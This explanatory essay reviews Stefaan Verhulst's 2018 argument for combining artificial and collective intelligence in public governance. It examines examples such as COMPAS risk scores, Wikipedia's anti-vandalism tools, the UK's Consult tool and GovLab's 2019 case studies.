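# Stefaan Verhulst on combining artificial and collective intelligence in governance

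## The 2018 paper and the problems it started from

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or produce knowledge by pooling what its members know and can do. Artificial intelligence here means software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to predict, sort or decide. In *Where and when AI and CI meet* (2018), the governance researcher Stefaan Verhulst proposed that public institutions could get more from the two together than from either alone, because each might make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

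Verhulst is a research professor at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering and a co-founder of the Governance Lab (GovLab). He was chief of research at the Markle Foundation for more than a decade, according to the GovLab's *Stefaan Verhulst* page. GovLab studies how institutions can govern better with data, technology and public participation. It calls itself an "action research center", meaning it tests ideas with institutions as well as writing about them.

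The five-page paper appeared online on 21 February 2018 in "Curmudgeon Corner", a column in the journal AI & Society for short opinion pieces on trends in technology. It expanded a blog post, *Augmented CI and Human-Driven AI*, which The Living Library's *Collective Intelligence* page lists under 9 November 2017. Verhulst worked from published examples, many of them news reports and project websites, rather than running an experiment, and closed with thirteen open questions for other researchers. He conceded that there was little evidence on what combining AI and collective intelligence achieves. He seems to have become slightly less confident between the two versions. In November he wrote that "the solution" may involve more interaction between AI and collective intelligence, but by February he called this "one potential avenue".

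### Data and connected people

Verhulst started from the premise that advances in technology have given policymakers two new assets, the data that agencies and companies collect and the people whose knowledge institutions can now reach through networks. A city can publish its datasets or open a consultation and still have no way of turning the result into a decision, so he argued that institutions also need new methods, using AI to work on the data and collective intelligence to draw on what people know. He called the larger project governance innovation, the idea that more data, new ways of using people's expertise and advances in science can together transform how societies govern. He contrasted this with "government" in the traditional sense.

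His first example of AI in government is FireCast, a tool that the New York City Fire Department uses to choose which buildings to inspect. The department must inspect about 330,000 of the city's million buildings, a staff member explained in Urban Omnibus' *The Analytics of Fire*. FireCast organises data from five city agencies into about 60 risk factors and lists the buildings most vulnerable to fire, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. The factors behind the department's risk-based inspections include earlier fires, building characteristics, violations and complaints, according to the City of New York's *Indicator Definitions*. Firefighters still do the inspections, but the software changes the order in which they visit buildings.

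As examples of collective intelligence, Verhulst pointed to patient groups and Foldit. In patient groups, people with an illness pool their experience and come up with new knowledge and even treatments. Foldit is an online puzzle game whose players manipulate models of enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in living things. Players don't need a scientific post, and researchers analyse the highest-scoring solutions. Because the game scores every entry, nobody has to read thousands of bad solutions to find a good one. Patient groups have no such score, and neither do most public consultations, such as a ministry's request for views on a draft law.

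### The risks of AI alone

Verhulst named three weaknesses of AI. The first is poor data. An AI system learns from past examples, called training data, and low quality at any stage (collection, processing, sharing, analysis or use) can spoil the result. He added that errors tend to compound as the data move from one stage to the next. As an invented example, suppose software ranks buildings for fire inspection, and tenants in one district rarely file complaints. The software would rank their buildings too low, inspectors would go there less often, and fewer violations would enter the records used for the next ranking.

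Another weakness is opacity. Verhulst called AI a "black box" and argued that its main advantage, reaching decisions that people could not, also makes those decisions hard to trust, since even the people who build a system may be unable to explain its output. He illustrated this with a news story about Facebook researchers who shut down two conversation programs after the programs drifted from English into a language of their own. The example is weak because it shows software behaving unexpectedly, not an official unable to tell a citizen why the software marked her as a risk. Opacity can also arise because a company keeps its model secret, a simpler cause that Verhulst did not separate out.

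The third weakness is bias against minorities and other vulnerable groups, which he said can be built into algorithms. His example of this was much better, but also more complicated than he indicated in his paper.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Verhulst wrote that some AI tools for predicting reoffending significantly overestimate how likely Black defendants are to commit further crimes, compared with white defendants. His source was *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods article that the American news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 alongside its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool.

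COMPAS came from a company named Northpointe. Defendants fill in a questionnaire, usually on arriving in jail, and the software turns their answers into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained the scores for Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, matched them with public criminal records, and counted a person as a reoffender if a new arrest followed within two years. It then merged the medium and high labels into one "higher risk" category and compared label with outcome for 7,214 people. The results for Black and white defendants were these:

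| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives (share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label) | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives (share of reoffenders with a low-risk label) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

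ProPublica's main criticism concerned false positives. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The opposite error, labelling someone who did reoffend as low risk, was more common for white defendants.

Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Defendants labelled higher-risk reoffended at roughly the same rate whatever their race, and that rate is what a judge who sees the label wants to know. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, called this standard predictive parity and confirmed that COMPAS met it at the cut-off ProPublica had used. Three outside researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed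 to show racial bias in the tool.

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their numbers right, but they divided by different totals. ProPublica looked at everyone who did not reoffend and counted how many had been labelled high risk, while Northpointe looked at everyone labelled high risk and counted how many reoffended. When one group reoffends at a higher rate than the other, an imperfect tool cannot in general produce equal rates for both groups on both measures.

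In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 400 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. There are 500 non-reoffenders in that group, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent. In group B it flags 400 people, 240 correctly and 160 wrongly. There are 600 non-reoffenders, so the rate is about 27 per cent. The tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, but it wrongly flags non-reoffenders in group A much more often.

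Chouldechova put the relation in one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPR and FNR cannot both match. In the Broward data the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so with equal PPV, at least one of the error rates had to differ between the groups.

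Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores in general. They wanted a given score to mean the same thing in each group, and average scores to be equal across groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who do not. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including human decision-makers, so adding a crowd of assessors would not remove the conflict. People could still decide which error a court should tolerate, and Chouldechova herself considers fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

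Later work qualified the earlier findings without overturning them. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to keep the COMPAS scores equally meaningful across groups while equalising the error rates of the accompanying labels, by enforcing each condition separately. By Chouldechova's equation, though, labels with equal error rates must then differ in predictive value.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whom it had not observed for a full two years, while dropping non-reoffenders observed for less than two years. Correcting this lowers the base rates to 43 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants, and the predictive values to 55 and 49 per cent. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did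 not reoffend. ProPublica's central finding still holds, but the predictive values that Northpointe cited as nearly equal appear slightly less so.

Verhulst did not mention this dispute, but he took a side in it by using the word "overestimate". Black defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label, so the label did not exaggerate their risk as a group. ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to have been wrongly labeled higher-risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. The example still supports his general worry about bias. It is also relevant to his worry about data, because "reoffending" in these figures means a new arrest. If police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, the base rates are biased, and checking scores against arrests will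 not detect it.

### The risks of collective intelligence alone

Verhulst wrote that, in theory, collective intelligence avoids some of the bias and exclusion found in AI because it is meant to bring more, and more varied, voices into a conversation. He then listed reasons why it falls short in practice.

An open call draws contributions of very uneven quality, and the one comment from someone who knows the subject may sit unread among thousands. It takes work to find that comment, and also to invite people, help them take part and edit what they send in. Verhulst called these burdens transaction costs and gave the example of Wikipedia, where volunteers create and edit the entries. The burdens tend to grow with the number of participants, so a consultation that attracts a crowd also has more to sort through. Small organisations without money or technical skills are the first to have trouble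 with this.

Participants also often work for free. Verhulst asked how organisers can avoid exploiting this labour, but he left the question open. The danger is that an institution collects something of value from unpaid people who may have no say in how it uses their work. Paying them would be fairer, but it would add to the costs that already keep such projects small.

His last concern was that a narrowly defined community can end up running a collective effort, leaving out marginalised groups who may have exactly the expertise the problem calls for. This weakens the theoretical advantage he had started with. A crowd drawn mostly from one part of society has much the same defect as a dataset drawn that way, and its size may make the result look representative.

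### The shape of the argument

Verhulst argued that AI and collective intelligence could help with each other's weaknesses. Collective intelligence often lacks enough labour, and AI can process large volumes of material with little human effort. AI has hidden biases and lacks public trust, and a varied group of people might notice the biases and give the system some legitimacy. He named the two combinations Augmented Collective Intelligence, in which AI helps participation grow, and Human-Driven Artificial Intelligence, in which groups of people check and shape AI.

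He claimed only that this would help with some of the problems, and he was right to limit the claim. Narrow participation and skewed data are too similar for one to be an obvious remedy for the other, and one of his closing questions was how to keep AI from bringing new biases into collective projects. The 2018 paper draws a two-way distinction rather than classifying tools in detail; GovLab's four-part scheme came a year later. The paper's third premise is that open governance, meaning transparent and participatory public decision-making, will bring AI and collective intelligence closer together.

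## How AI and collective intelligence are meant to help each other

Augmented Collective Intelligence, the first of Verhulst's two combinations, is meant to reduce the transaction costs of participation. Verhulst suggested that AI could handle enough of the inviting and sorting for a project to include many more people without adding many staff.

### Where AI enters a participation process

Verhulst thought software could first help find people and groups with something relevant to contribute, by searching maps of community organisations, directories of experts and geographic data. Once contributions arrive, software can group similar ones, filter out abuse and estimate how participants feel about a proposal (sentiment analysis). He thought such techniques could even partly automate acting on what people say. That is a much bigger step than sorting contributions, because deciding which objection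 should change a draft law is the policymaker's job.

One of Verhulst's examples was Notice and Comment, a website where people could comment on proposed policies. It used an AI tool named Regendus to draw insights from large numbers of comments. He described the site's purpose but gave no figures on how well it worked.

His other example was Wikipedia, where bots (programs that edit pages with little or no human help) clean up vandalism and sort articles into categories. In the same sentence he called Wikipedia "ailing", citing *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012) by Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues. He did not mention that these researchers thought automated tools had contributed to Wikipedia's decline.

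The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. To find out whether newcomers had got worse, the researchers and some Wikipedia volunteers rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who meant well stayed fairly steady from 2006 on. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit from their first session undone by other editors rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. The share still editing two months or more after they started fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

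Some of the tools were fully automated bots. The busiest, ClueBot NG, removed more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools, such as Huggle, queued suspicious edits for a person to approve or reject with one click. Most tool-based rejections of newcomers came from these human-operated programs, not from the bots that Verhulst praised.

Halfaker and colleagues also tested whether rejection through a tool drove newcomers away more than rejection by hand. Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers it did, but the estimate is very imprecise (p = 0.047). The estimated odds of staying were almost nine times lower after a tool-based rejection, with a 95 per cent interval from almost no difference to a far larger one. A sample of 100,000 newcomers gives a more precise estimate, with the odds roughly halved, though that sample includes vandals.

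One likely reason is that newcomers' objections often went unanswered. Wikipedia's custom is for a newcomer who disagrees with a rejection to raise it on the article's discussion page. Editors who had rejected the edit by hand replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010. Huggle users replied 7 per cent of the time on average, and the major bots had no way of replying.

The study is observational, and Wikipedia's rules were also getting harder for newcomers to change in those years, so the tools probably explain only part of the decline. The study still complicates Verhulst's account of the benefit, because the tools saved experienced editors a lot of work partly by cutting out the conversations in which newcomers learned how Wikipedia worked.

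### A test on consultation responses

Software that analyses responses to a public consultation can lose what a response says, even if no response is deleted. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and its Incubator for AI built a tool named Consult to analyse them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reported the Incubator's first test of the tool on a live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked for views on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and received about 2,000 responses.

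Consult first reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which policy staff can edit. A language model then tags each answer with one or more themes from the list. In the Scottish test six reviewers divided the answers among themselves and corrected the tags. The evaluators compared the tags before and after correction, using a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

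TP is the number of themes that both the software and the reviewer assigned, FP the number that only the software assigned, and FN the number that only the reviewer assigned. If the software assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the answer scores 4/5, or 0.8. The average score across all answers was 0.76, and reviewers left 60 per cent of answers unchanged. The median check took 23 seconds.

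This is a good result, but the reviewers saw the software's tags before making their own decisions. A reviewer with hundreds of answers to check may accept a tag she would not have chosen herself, which would raise the score. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so some disagreement is normal even without software.

The evaluators argued that officials care more about which themes rank highest than about exact counts, and the rankings changed little. Most themes moved by about one place or less, though on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. In the evaluators' example question, the software and the reviewers disagreed about which theme came first. The software counted 318 answers for one theme and 277 for another, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

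Consult was worst at identifying arguments missing from its list of themes. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it only 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had missed something they thought worth recording. Some uses of "Other" were slips or a way to mark general hostility. Reviewers later noticed that most of the missing themes had been in a longer list, which Consult had shortened before tagging began. Crowds are useful partly because someone may think of something that officials have not, and a short list of common themes is a poor way to find such ideas.

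A larger test followed in a review of the water industry, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Its F1 scores were 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government also announced that Consult agreed with at least one group 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the software, which had two chances to match. The F1 scores are fairer evidence, and suggest that on routine sorting Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

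### Three claims about public input

Human-Driven Artificial Intelligence, the other combination, puts groups of people to work on AI systems. Verhulst hoped they would expose bias in data, help design systems, state their moral preferences and improve performance. He also wanted them to help decide whether a troubling system should be built at all. He moved quickly between the claims that public input makes AI more accurate, more legitimate and easier to understand. These claims need different evidence, because a prediction can improve without anyone trusting it more, and people can accept a system they do not understand.

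For accuracy, he cited an MIT experiment with FeatureHub, a website where many people help build one prediction model. In *FeatureHub*, Smith, Wedge and Veeramachaneni (2018) sought help with "features", the measurable facts from which a model makes its predictions. For example, whether a user of the rental site Airbnb speaks a particular country's language might help predict where she will travel. Contributors write a short piece of code for each feature, and the platform combines the features and trains a model automatically.

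The researchers hired 41 freelance data scientists at up to $45 an hour, and 32 of them submitted at least one feature. The two tasks were the Airbnb prediction and predicting apartment prices using data from Sberbank, a Russian bank. Each person had at most about two and a half hours per task. The researchers then compared the combined models with entries to public competitions on the same data, where people had worked for weeks or months.

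| | Airbnb destinations | Apartment prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the best entry, on the competition's own scale | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Rank | 1,089th of 1,461 | 2,067th of 2,536 |

Smith and colleagues called the results competitive, and the gaps in score were small, but roughly three-quarters of the entries beat the Airbnb model and about four-fifths beat the other. Pooling did help on apartment prices, where the group's model beat the best model built from one person's features by 0.06 points. The work was less collective than the headcount suggests, because one person submitted 1,444 of the 1,952 features, many of them nearly identical and apparently aimed at earning a bonus.

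Verhulst's description of this as "crowdsourced expertise" is fair, but the crowd consisted of paid specialists who could program. The experiment suggests that several specialists can do better than one on a technical task. It has little bearing on whether the public can make a government's AI more accurate. His other example of better performance is research on artificial neurons that learn from one another as people do, which uses an idea from social life but involves no crowd.

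### Moral preferences and legitimacy

Verhulst's example of people stating moral preferences was Moral Machine, an MIT website that shows visitors situations in which a driverless car cannot avoid killing someone and asks which outcome they prefer. A carmaker or regulator could learn from the answers what visitors think, but neither has to act on them. The visitors also chose to take part, so it isn't obvious why everyone else on the road would consider a car programmed to follow these answers legitimate.

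In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules with broad support. About half of the ideas in these rules matched those in Anthropic's own rules, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's rules, and it showed less bias across nine social categories. None of these tests measured whether people trusted the model more.

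### What happened to Facebook's chatbots

The claim about understanding goes back to Verhulst's "black box" worry, which he illustrated with Facebook's chatbots. He quoted the researchers as saying they had to shut the bots down "because things got out of hand". Those words do not appear to be the researchers' own, since the news story he cited, Firstpost's *Facebook researchers shut down AI bots that started speaking in a language* (2017), took them from another outlet, Tech Times.

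Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with another program and earned points for good deals. When the researchers let both programs change during practice, the language drifted away from English because the programs earned no points for good English. The researchers therefore kept one program fixed, and after every four practice updates they gave the other an update based on the human negotiations. Facebook described the drift and the remedy in a blog post in June 2017, about six weeks before the headlines about a shutdown.

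Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" at the time. He objected that reporters had confused changing the parameters of an experiment with unplugging an AI, as Sneha (2017) recounts in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson similarly explained that the researchers had not set out to study the private language. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, also rejected the story that the researchers had shut the programs down out of fear. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, and a private shorthand didn't help with that.

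The example therefore works against Verhulst's point, because the researchers could explain the strange behaviour and knew how to prevent it. It better illustrates Human-Driven Artificial Intelligence, because negotiations between people kept the programs using English. Those people were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They earned 15 cents per conversation, with a 5-cent bonus for a top score, which is close to the free labour that Verhulst worried about.

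A crowd might notice that an AI system treats one neighbourhood oddly without being any closer to knowing why. Verhulst seems to have been unsure whether collective intelligence can help people understand AI's decisions. He first suggested that it could "demystify" the analysis of data, then listed this among his open questions.

### Open governance as the link

Verhulst's third premise is that open governance will blur the line between AI and collective intelligence. He conceded that the weaknesses of both can clash with openness, but thought making either one more open would involve the other. An agency that wants to open up an AI system needs the collective intelligence of people who can examine it. A collective intelligence project that wants to expand beyond its usual participants needs to find new ones and handle their contributions, and AI can help with both.

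The logic is sound for an institution that already wants to be open. Verhulst wrote that open governance "will drive" the two together, but he did not explain why an institution would choose openness. A ministry can buy software to read consultation responses just to save money, and tell nobody how the software works. The Incubator for AI published Consult's code, so outsiders can inspect each step of the process, but they can't tell from the code why a language model gave a particular answer the wrong label.

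The line between artificial and collective intelligence can also blur when AI contributes to solutions itself. *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues, 2025) treats AI as both a tool for groups and a participant in them, while Verhulst mostly thought of it as a tool.

### Risks that Verhulst left as questions

Four of Verhulst's thirteen closing questions concern Augmented Collective Intelligence, four concern Human-Driven Artificial Intelligence, and five concern open governance. He asked whether combining artificial and collective intelligence requires new institutions, and whether it requires a "Magna Carta" setting out duties, ways to seek redress and prohibited uses. He also asked about the risks of combining them.

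One risk is that AI brings new biases into a collective project. A language model might misread people who write in dialect or in a second language, and their views would then count for less in the totals. The average scores for Consult cannot reveal this, because a tool can do well overall and badly for a small group. But officials can test for it. When the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated another consultation tool, they checked whether it was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics.

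Verhulst also asked how to ensure that wide and diverse audiences can take part when AI leads the process. Sorting responses faster does not change who responds. The Independent Water Commission, which ran the water review, also considered surveys by the campaign groups Organise and 38 Degrees, so people reached by a campaign had another way to be heard. AI might help find people whom nobody has reached, as Verhulst hoped, but a program that searches existing maps and directories will tend to find people already listed in them.

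Verhulst asked whether collective governance could reduce the power imbalances that AI creates. In a consultation, whoever approves the list of themes has a good deal of power over what the public appears to have said, and respondents usually have no part in that step. Respondents may also get unequal attention. In the water review, staff read stakeholders' responses in detail as well as running the software. The 22 hours of expert checking come to less than two seconds per response, which is far too little time to read them all.

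Finally, he asked whether a crowd gives an AI system more legitimacy than a panel of experts would. That probably depends on what needs approval. Experts are better at finding technical faults, such as the mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS data that an outside researcher uncovered. But defendants, victims and their neighbours, unlike a statistician, have a stake in which errors a court tolerates. A crowd can speak for them only if it includes them, and neither an open website nor a paid pool of data scientists ensures that.

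## What GovLab found in five real projects in 2019

For *Identifying Citizens’ Needs by Combining AI and CI* (2019), Verhulst and his GovLab colleagues Zahuranec and Young interviewed people who had run or supplied projects combining AI and collective intelligence. The paper presents five case studies, a classification of tools and advice for officials.

Dubai The Model Centre, a government department that promotes good practice in public services, commissioned the work. Each year, the centre studies what users of Dubai's government services need and expect, and it wanted to know whether AI and collective intelligence could reveal expectations that ordinary surveys miss. The researchers searched online databases and found 20 initiatives to examine more closely. They dropped six that relied largely on AI alone or on collective intelligence alone, including a US Department of Homeland Security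 chatbot. They chose five of the remaining 14 that seemed most useful for assessing citizens' needs and most likely to offer lessons for other places.

GovLab wanted instructive projects that nobody had analysed in detail, so it passed over Better Reykjavik, a well-studied website for residents' ideas. It did not intend the sample to be comprehensive or representative. The researchers had no first-hand experience of the five projects. They worked from documents and from interviews with the organisers and suppliers, who could explain what had gone wrong from their side but say less about how participants saw it.

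### The passport consultation

In 2016 the US State Department expected more than 20 million Americans to apply for or renew a passport the following year, the most in its history. Americans had needed a passport or similar document to return from Canada, Mexico or the Caribbean since 2007, and many of the ten-year passports issued around then were about to expire. Staff worried that the application process was confusing, but they had few ways to learn what annoyed people. The department and USAGov, the federal government's public information service, brought in Insights.US, a company that sells consultation software. They asked the public one question about how the department could make applying simpler and easier.

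The Postal Service and the White House publicised the site. In all, 1,436 people registered and almost 1,000 answered. The site then asked each respondent to highlight the main point of their answer, in up to 200 characters, and asked other users to do it if the respondent didn't. Text-mining software searched the highlighted passages for shared keywords and proposed groups of similar passages. Users said whether they agreed with the passages matched to theirs. They could also draft a sentence summarising a group, but the company's staff reviewed every summary before publication and admitted that users still found them hard to write.

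Staff at Insights.US then checked the groups and worked out what the answers in each had in common, which produced nine "insights". People most often asked for an online process. They also asked for plainer language on forms, easier access to passport offices and help through online chat. The department replied to each insight, and Insights.US emailed the reply to everyone whose comment was in that group. This was probably the project's best feature, because people could see how the department had responded to the issue they raised.

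The software did little of the work, and the department could have managed without it. A thousand passages of 200 characters come to about 35,000 words, which one official could read in an afternoon. The consultation shows a workable way to divide the job between software, users and staff, but it does not test whether AI cuts transaction costs when a crowd writes more than anyone could read.

The effect on passports is harder to establish. Insights.US claimed, based on its own exit survey, that the department had made changes corresponding to 82 per cent of the recommendations. No whole number out of nine comes to 82 per cent, so the company must have counted something other than the nine insights. Some of the changes were only promises of further study. USAGov (2017) listed the start of research into round-the-clock support and renewal reminders, as well as efforts with other agencies to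 simplify paperwork. It acknowledged that some of the public's ideas were already under way.

The department responded to the most popular request by saying it was developing online renewal, according to FedScoop's *Crowdsourced suggestions for passport process get a close look from State Department*. The service became fully available in September 2024, according to the Associated Press's *Americans can now renew their passports online. Here’s how* (2024), more than seven years after the consultation.

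The clearest benefit may have been inside the department, where the summary helped staff win support for changes. USAGov credited that support to the opinions of "a large sample of the population". But the respondents were people who happened to see a link and chose to answer, so the department could not tell how common their complaints were among other applicants.

### Too few participants in Paris and Washington

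The Métropole du Grand Paris, a public body that coordinates 131 municipalities in and around Paris, had to write a digital development strategy. It bought Assembl, a discussion platform designed for at least 100 participants, but only 80 people took part. The Métropole was two years old and unelected, with 55 staff for an area of 7.2 million people. Its leaders did not think they had the standing to approach the public directly, so they invited local civil servants instead.

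Many of the civil servants were reluctant to post without their superiors' approval. Organisers told them to give personal opinions and let them use pseudonyms, but this did little to reassure some of them. The Métropole also invited companies that had approached its table at a technology conference, and staff complained that the companies "were not there to debate but were there to sell". The software grouped similar comments, and staff combined the results with what they had heard at face-to-face workshops. Staff still found the exercise useful because the civil servants who posted knew the subject well.

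POPVOX, a website founded by a former congressional staffer and two partners, lets Americans support or oppose bills in Congress and sends their views to their own representatives. It checks names and addresses so that lawmakers hear only from constituents. In 2019 a major resolution on the president's declaration of a national emergency drew reactions from 88 users, with none from some states. The site displays reactions on a map, which can make a handful of votes look representative of local opinion, though its managers say it is not a poll. Verhulst and colleagues could not find out how many congressional offices used the messages.

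POPVOX's AI was originally a program that copied information about bills from Congress's website. Congress later published the same information in machine-readable files, and POPVOX switched to those.

Neither project received more contributions than people could handle. Verhulst had suggested in 2018 that AI could also help find participants. That would have been more useful here than sorting contributions, but none of the five projects used AI for it. The State Department looked for participants through well-known partners, and the Métropole did so from a table at a conference.

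### Whether Camden's index is collective intelligence

The London borough of Camden built its Resident Index when it was facing large budget cuts. Residents had complained that one part of the council did not know about their dealings with another. The index, launched in 2013, compares records from 17 council systems, including housing, parking, libraries and social services. Involve's *Camden Resident Index (CRI)* puts the number at 16. IBM's software estimates how likely it is that two records describe the same person. A "Stuart McDonnell" on housing benefit and a "Steward MacDonald" with a parking permit may be one man. A similar name raises the estimate, while a different address or date of birth lowers it. Staff check the matches, and the software learns from those they confirm.

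The index cost about £333,000 to launch and £50,000 a year to maintain. According to IBM, enquiries that used to take an hour now take minutes. In 2017 the index helped the council recover 14 illegally sublet properties.

Verhulst and colleagues treated the council employees who enter the data as the collective intelligence. They called this passive crowdsourcing, in which people produce something useful as a side effect of their ordinary activity. The label partly fits, because the index connects knowledge that different employees hold. A housing officer about to visit a tenant can find out that social services are involved and ask the social worker for the information she needs. But by this standard almost any database that several clerks fill in, including a payroll, would count as collective intelligence, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

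The residents described in the records have no active part in the index, so it does not add the varied voices Verhulst hoped for in 2018. A resident who applies for a parking permit is not offering the council ideas, and may not know that software will compare the application with their council tax record. The council consulted a panel that included members of the public, but GovLab could not establish what difference the panel made.

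Camden Council's *Using address data to unlock insightful citizen master data* (2019) fairly describes the index as a way to link records and produce a "Golden View" of citizen data. The council noted in its data protection assessment that the index increases the imbalance of power between the council and residents. *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018) included Camden in a study of "citizen scoring", although the index gives residents no score. Camden's experience is useful to a council that wants to join up its records, but it offers little evidence about public participation.

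### Carrot Rewards and its step counts

Carrot Rewards was a Canadian phone app that gave people loyalty points, worth four Canadian cents a day, for reaching a personal step goal. They could earn more by taking short health quizzes. Governments helped fund the app and received aggregated data on users' activity and health knowledge. The company had to buy the points from loyalty schemes, and it went bankrupt in June 2019 when it could not raise enough new money. A few weeks earlier, it had told GovLab about plans to expand abroad.

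Verhulst and colleagues cited a "third-party" study of the Carrot Rewards app and wrote that 52 per cent of users who began below the national average had increased their steps by 16 per cent. The study, *Evaluating the Carrot Rewards App, a Population-Level Incentive-Based Intervention Promoting Step Counts* (Mitchell, White and colleagues, 2018), has different results, and at least one of its authors worked for the company behind the app. It followed 32,229 users for 12 weeks. About half were "physically inactive", meaning that they took fewer than 5,000 steps a day at the start.

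| | Steps a day at the start | Steps a day in week 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 6,511 | 6,627 | +116 |
| Inactive users | 3,761 | 4,635 | +874 |
| Active users | 8,778 | 8,297 | −481 |

The overall gain was less than 2 per cent, and the study had no control group. Some of the contrast between active and inactive users would probably have appeared without the app, through regression to the mean. People who walked unusually little or unusually often during the fortnight when the app measured their starting level would tend to return towards their usual amount afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues raised another possibility, that people simply carried their phones more often to earn points.

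A year-long follow-up also lacked a control group. Mitchell, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Commercial app use linked with sustained physical activity in two Canadian provinces*, found that people with step data for all 52 weeks increased their walking by 885 steps a day, while those with data for fewer than 24 weeks reduced theirs by roughly 390 to 470. The app may have caused the difference, but people who are walking more also have more reason to keep an app that pays them for it.

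Better evidence came from a budget cut that led Carrot to withdraw its daily rewards in Ontario in December 2018, while keeping them in British Columbia and in Newfoundland and Labrador. The rewards had made up 90 per cent of what Ontario users could earn by walking. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* (Spilsbury, Wilk and colleagues, 2023) compared the three provinces. Users in Ontario took 367 fewer steps a day after the rewards ended, but the count also fell by 169 in British Columbia and by 93 in Newfoundland and Labrador. The withdrawal therefore seems to explain only about 200 to 270 of the 367 steps.

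The rewards probably got people to walk a little more, but Carrot's users were not working on a shared problem or giving their views on policy. Governments learned from the users' pooled data, much as Camden learned from its clerks' records.

### Four classes of tool

Verhulst and colleagues sorted 13 tools by their main purpose. Five came from the case studies, and the other eight from a shorter review.

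| Class | What people contribute | What the software does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive insight | Ideas and answers to questions | Groups ideas or shows which are popular | Insights.US, Assembl |
| Data analysis | Simple data, often from ordinary activity | Combines the data so that staff can find patterns | Camden Resident Index, Carrot Rewards |
| Crowdlaw (using technology to let the public take part in lawmaking) | Views on laws or government actions | Collects the views and sends them to the authority | POPVOX, Better Reykjavik |
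| Streamlined service delivery | Questions and requests | Answers them and learns from experience | A plan to use IBM's Watson on New York's 311 information line |

New York had not put the Watson plan into practice by August 2019, so the last class had no working example. The boundaries between classes are also loose. Verhulst and colleagues wrote that Camden's index helps a government deliver services, but they classed it under data analysis.

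The 2018 distinction depends on whether AI is helping people take part or people are improving AI. The four classes group projects by what a public body wants to achieve, and they mostly subdivide Augmented Collective Intelligence. None of them is for projects meant to check AI. Camden's staff improve the matching software when they confirm its suggested matches, but the council built the index to learn about residents.

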